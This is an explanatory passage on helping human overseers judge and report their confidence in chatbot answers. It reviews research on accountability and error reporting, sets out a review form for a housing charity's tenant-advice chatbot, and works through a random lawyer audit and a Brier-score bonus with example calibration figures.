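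The closest evidence comes from other kinds of work. Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units in 1996 and found more recorded drug errors in units where nurses described better leadership and working relationships. She concluded that staff in those units were more willing to report mistakes. With only eight units and no random assignment, the study is suggestive at best, but it gives a reason not to assume that the team reporting the fewest doubts is the most reliable.

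Having to justify their judgements can help overseers report their uncertainty accurately. In an experiment that Philip Tetlock and Jae Il Kim published in 1987, people predicted how others would answer a personality questionnaire. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability works best when people don't know their audience's view. People who know it often move towards it. A manager who has just praised the AI system is therefore a poor choice of audience for an overseer's doubts.

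These studies concern accountability and workplace climate, and don't test whether feeling little control makes people hide their doubts. An overseer who feels powerless might also convince herself that a tidy answer is right. Confidential reports could help people who are afraid to admit doubt, but they wouldn't help her because she would no longer be aware of any.

### A review form for 100 AI answers

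Suppose a housing charity wants to review 100 chatbot answers to tenants' questions. An overseer without legal training reads all of them, and a housing lawyer has time to check 20. For each answer, the overseer's form asks for the probability that "this answer contains no error that would change what the tenant should do".

Nobody has tested the form as a whole. In the last column of the table, "reasoning only" marks the elements that no experiment directly supports.

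| What the overseer does | Basis | How directly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Practises on 20 other answers with known verdicts, and sees her average confidence next to her accuracy | Feedback training by Ma and colleagues | Tested on people's own predictions before AI advice |
| On hard questions, gives her own answer and a probability before seeing the chatbot's | Experiments on answering first | Tested with AI advice, with mixed results |
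| Reads the chatbot's answer and gives a probability from 0% to 100%, or ticks "no basis for judging" | Disagreement about words; soft labels | Probabilities tested on images; the tick box is reasoning only |
| Before accepting an answer that could cost a tenant a lot, writes one reason it might be wrong | Koriat and colleagues; Ma and colleagues | Tested on people's own answers, not on AI answers |
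| Notes what she checked and whether she found support, a contradiction or nothing, then gives a new probability | Recchia and colleagues' finding that people treat a lack of contradiction as confirmation | The repeated probabilities have been used in research; the benefit of the note is reasoning only |
| Chooses separately whether to accept, correct, reject or refer the answer | The difference between doubt and the cost of an error | Reasoning only |
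| After the last answer, spreads 100% over ranges for the number of wrong answers | Haran and colleagues | Tested on temperatures; does not reliably lower confidence |
| Reports probabilities that her manager sees only as averages | Research on error reporting and accountability | Reasoning only |

If entering a probability takes 30 seconds, doing so for each of the 100 answers adds 50 minutes. The extra questions about hard or risky answers would take longer, so the form doesn't ask them every time.

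After the overseer has finished, the charity draws 20 of the 100 answers at random and sends them to the lawyer without the overseer's probabilities. Because any answer could be drawn, the overseer has a reason to be honest about all of them. If the lawyer can't decide whether an answer is right, the charity leaves it out of the score. The charity can ask a second overseer for an opinion, but it shouldn't pay the two for agreeing.

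The charity then picks one of the lawyer's settled answers at random and pays a $20 bonus with probability 1 minus the Brier penalty. If the overseer gave more than one probability for the chatbot's answer, another random draw determines which one counts. She learns beforehand that honest reports give her the best chance of the bonus, and she can ask for the formula. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, payment and immediate feedback together made people reject more wrong answers, but this bonus is untested in AI review.

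Suppose the lawyer finds that 15 of the 20 answers are correct. The table shows how three overseers would score.

| Probabilities reported | Calibration gap | Discrimination | Average penalty | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for correct answers, 60% for wrong ones | 7.5 points | 30 points | 0.098 | 90% |
| 75% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 81% |
| 100% for every answer | 25 points | 0 | 0.250 | 75% |

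The first overseer has the best score although she is slightly overconfident, because she can tell many of the wrong answers from the right ones. The charity should show her the calibration gap and the discrimination as well as the score, because if she is consistently overconfident, she can lower her estimates, but if she can't tell right answers from wrong ones, she needs better sources or a specialist.

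One batch has only 20 checked answers. With so few, chance alone would typically move the calibration gap by 7 to 10 points, so her gap of 7.5 points may not reflect overconfidence. After five batches, the typical error would fall to 3 or 4 points, and the charity could begin to tell whether she is overconfident.
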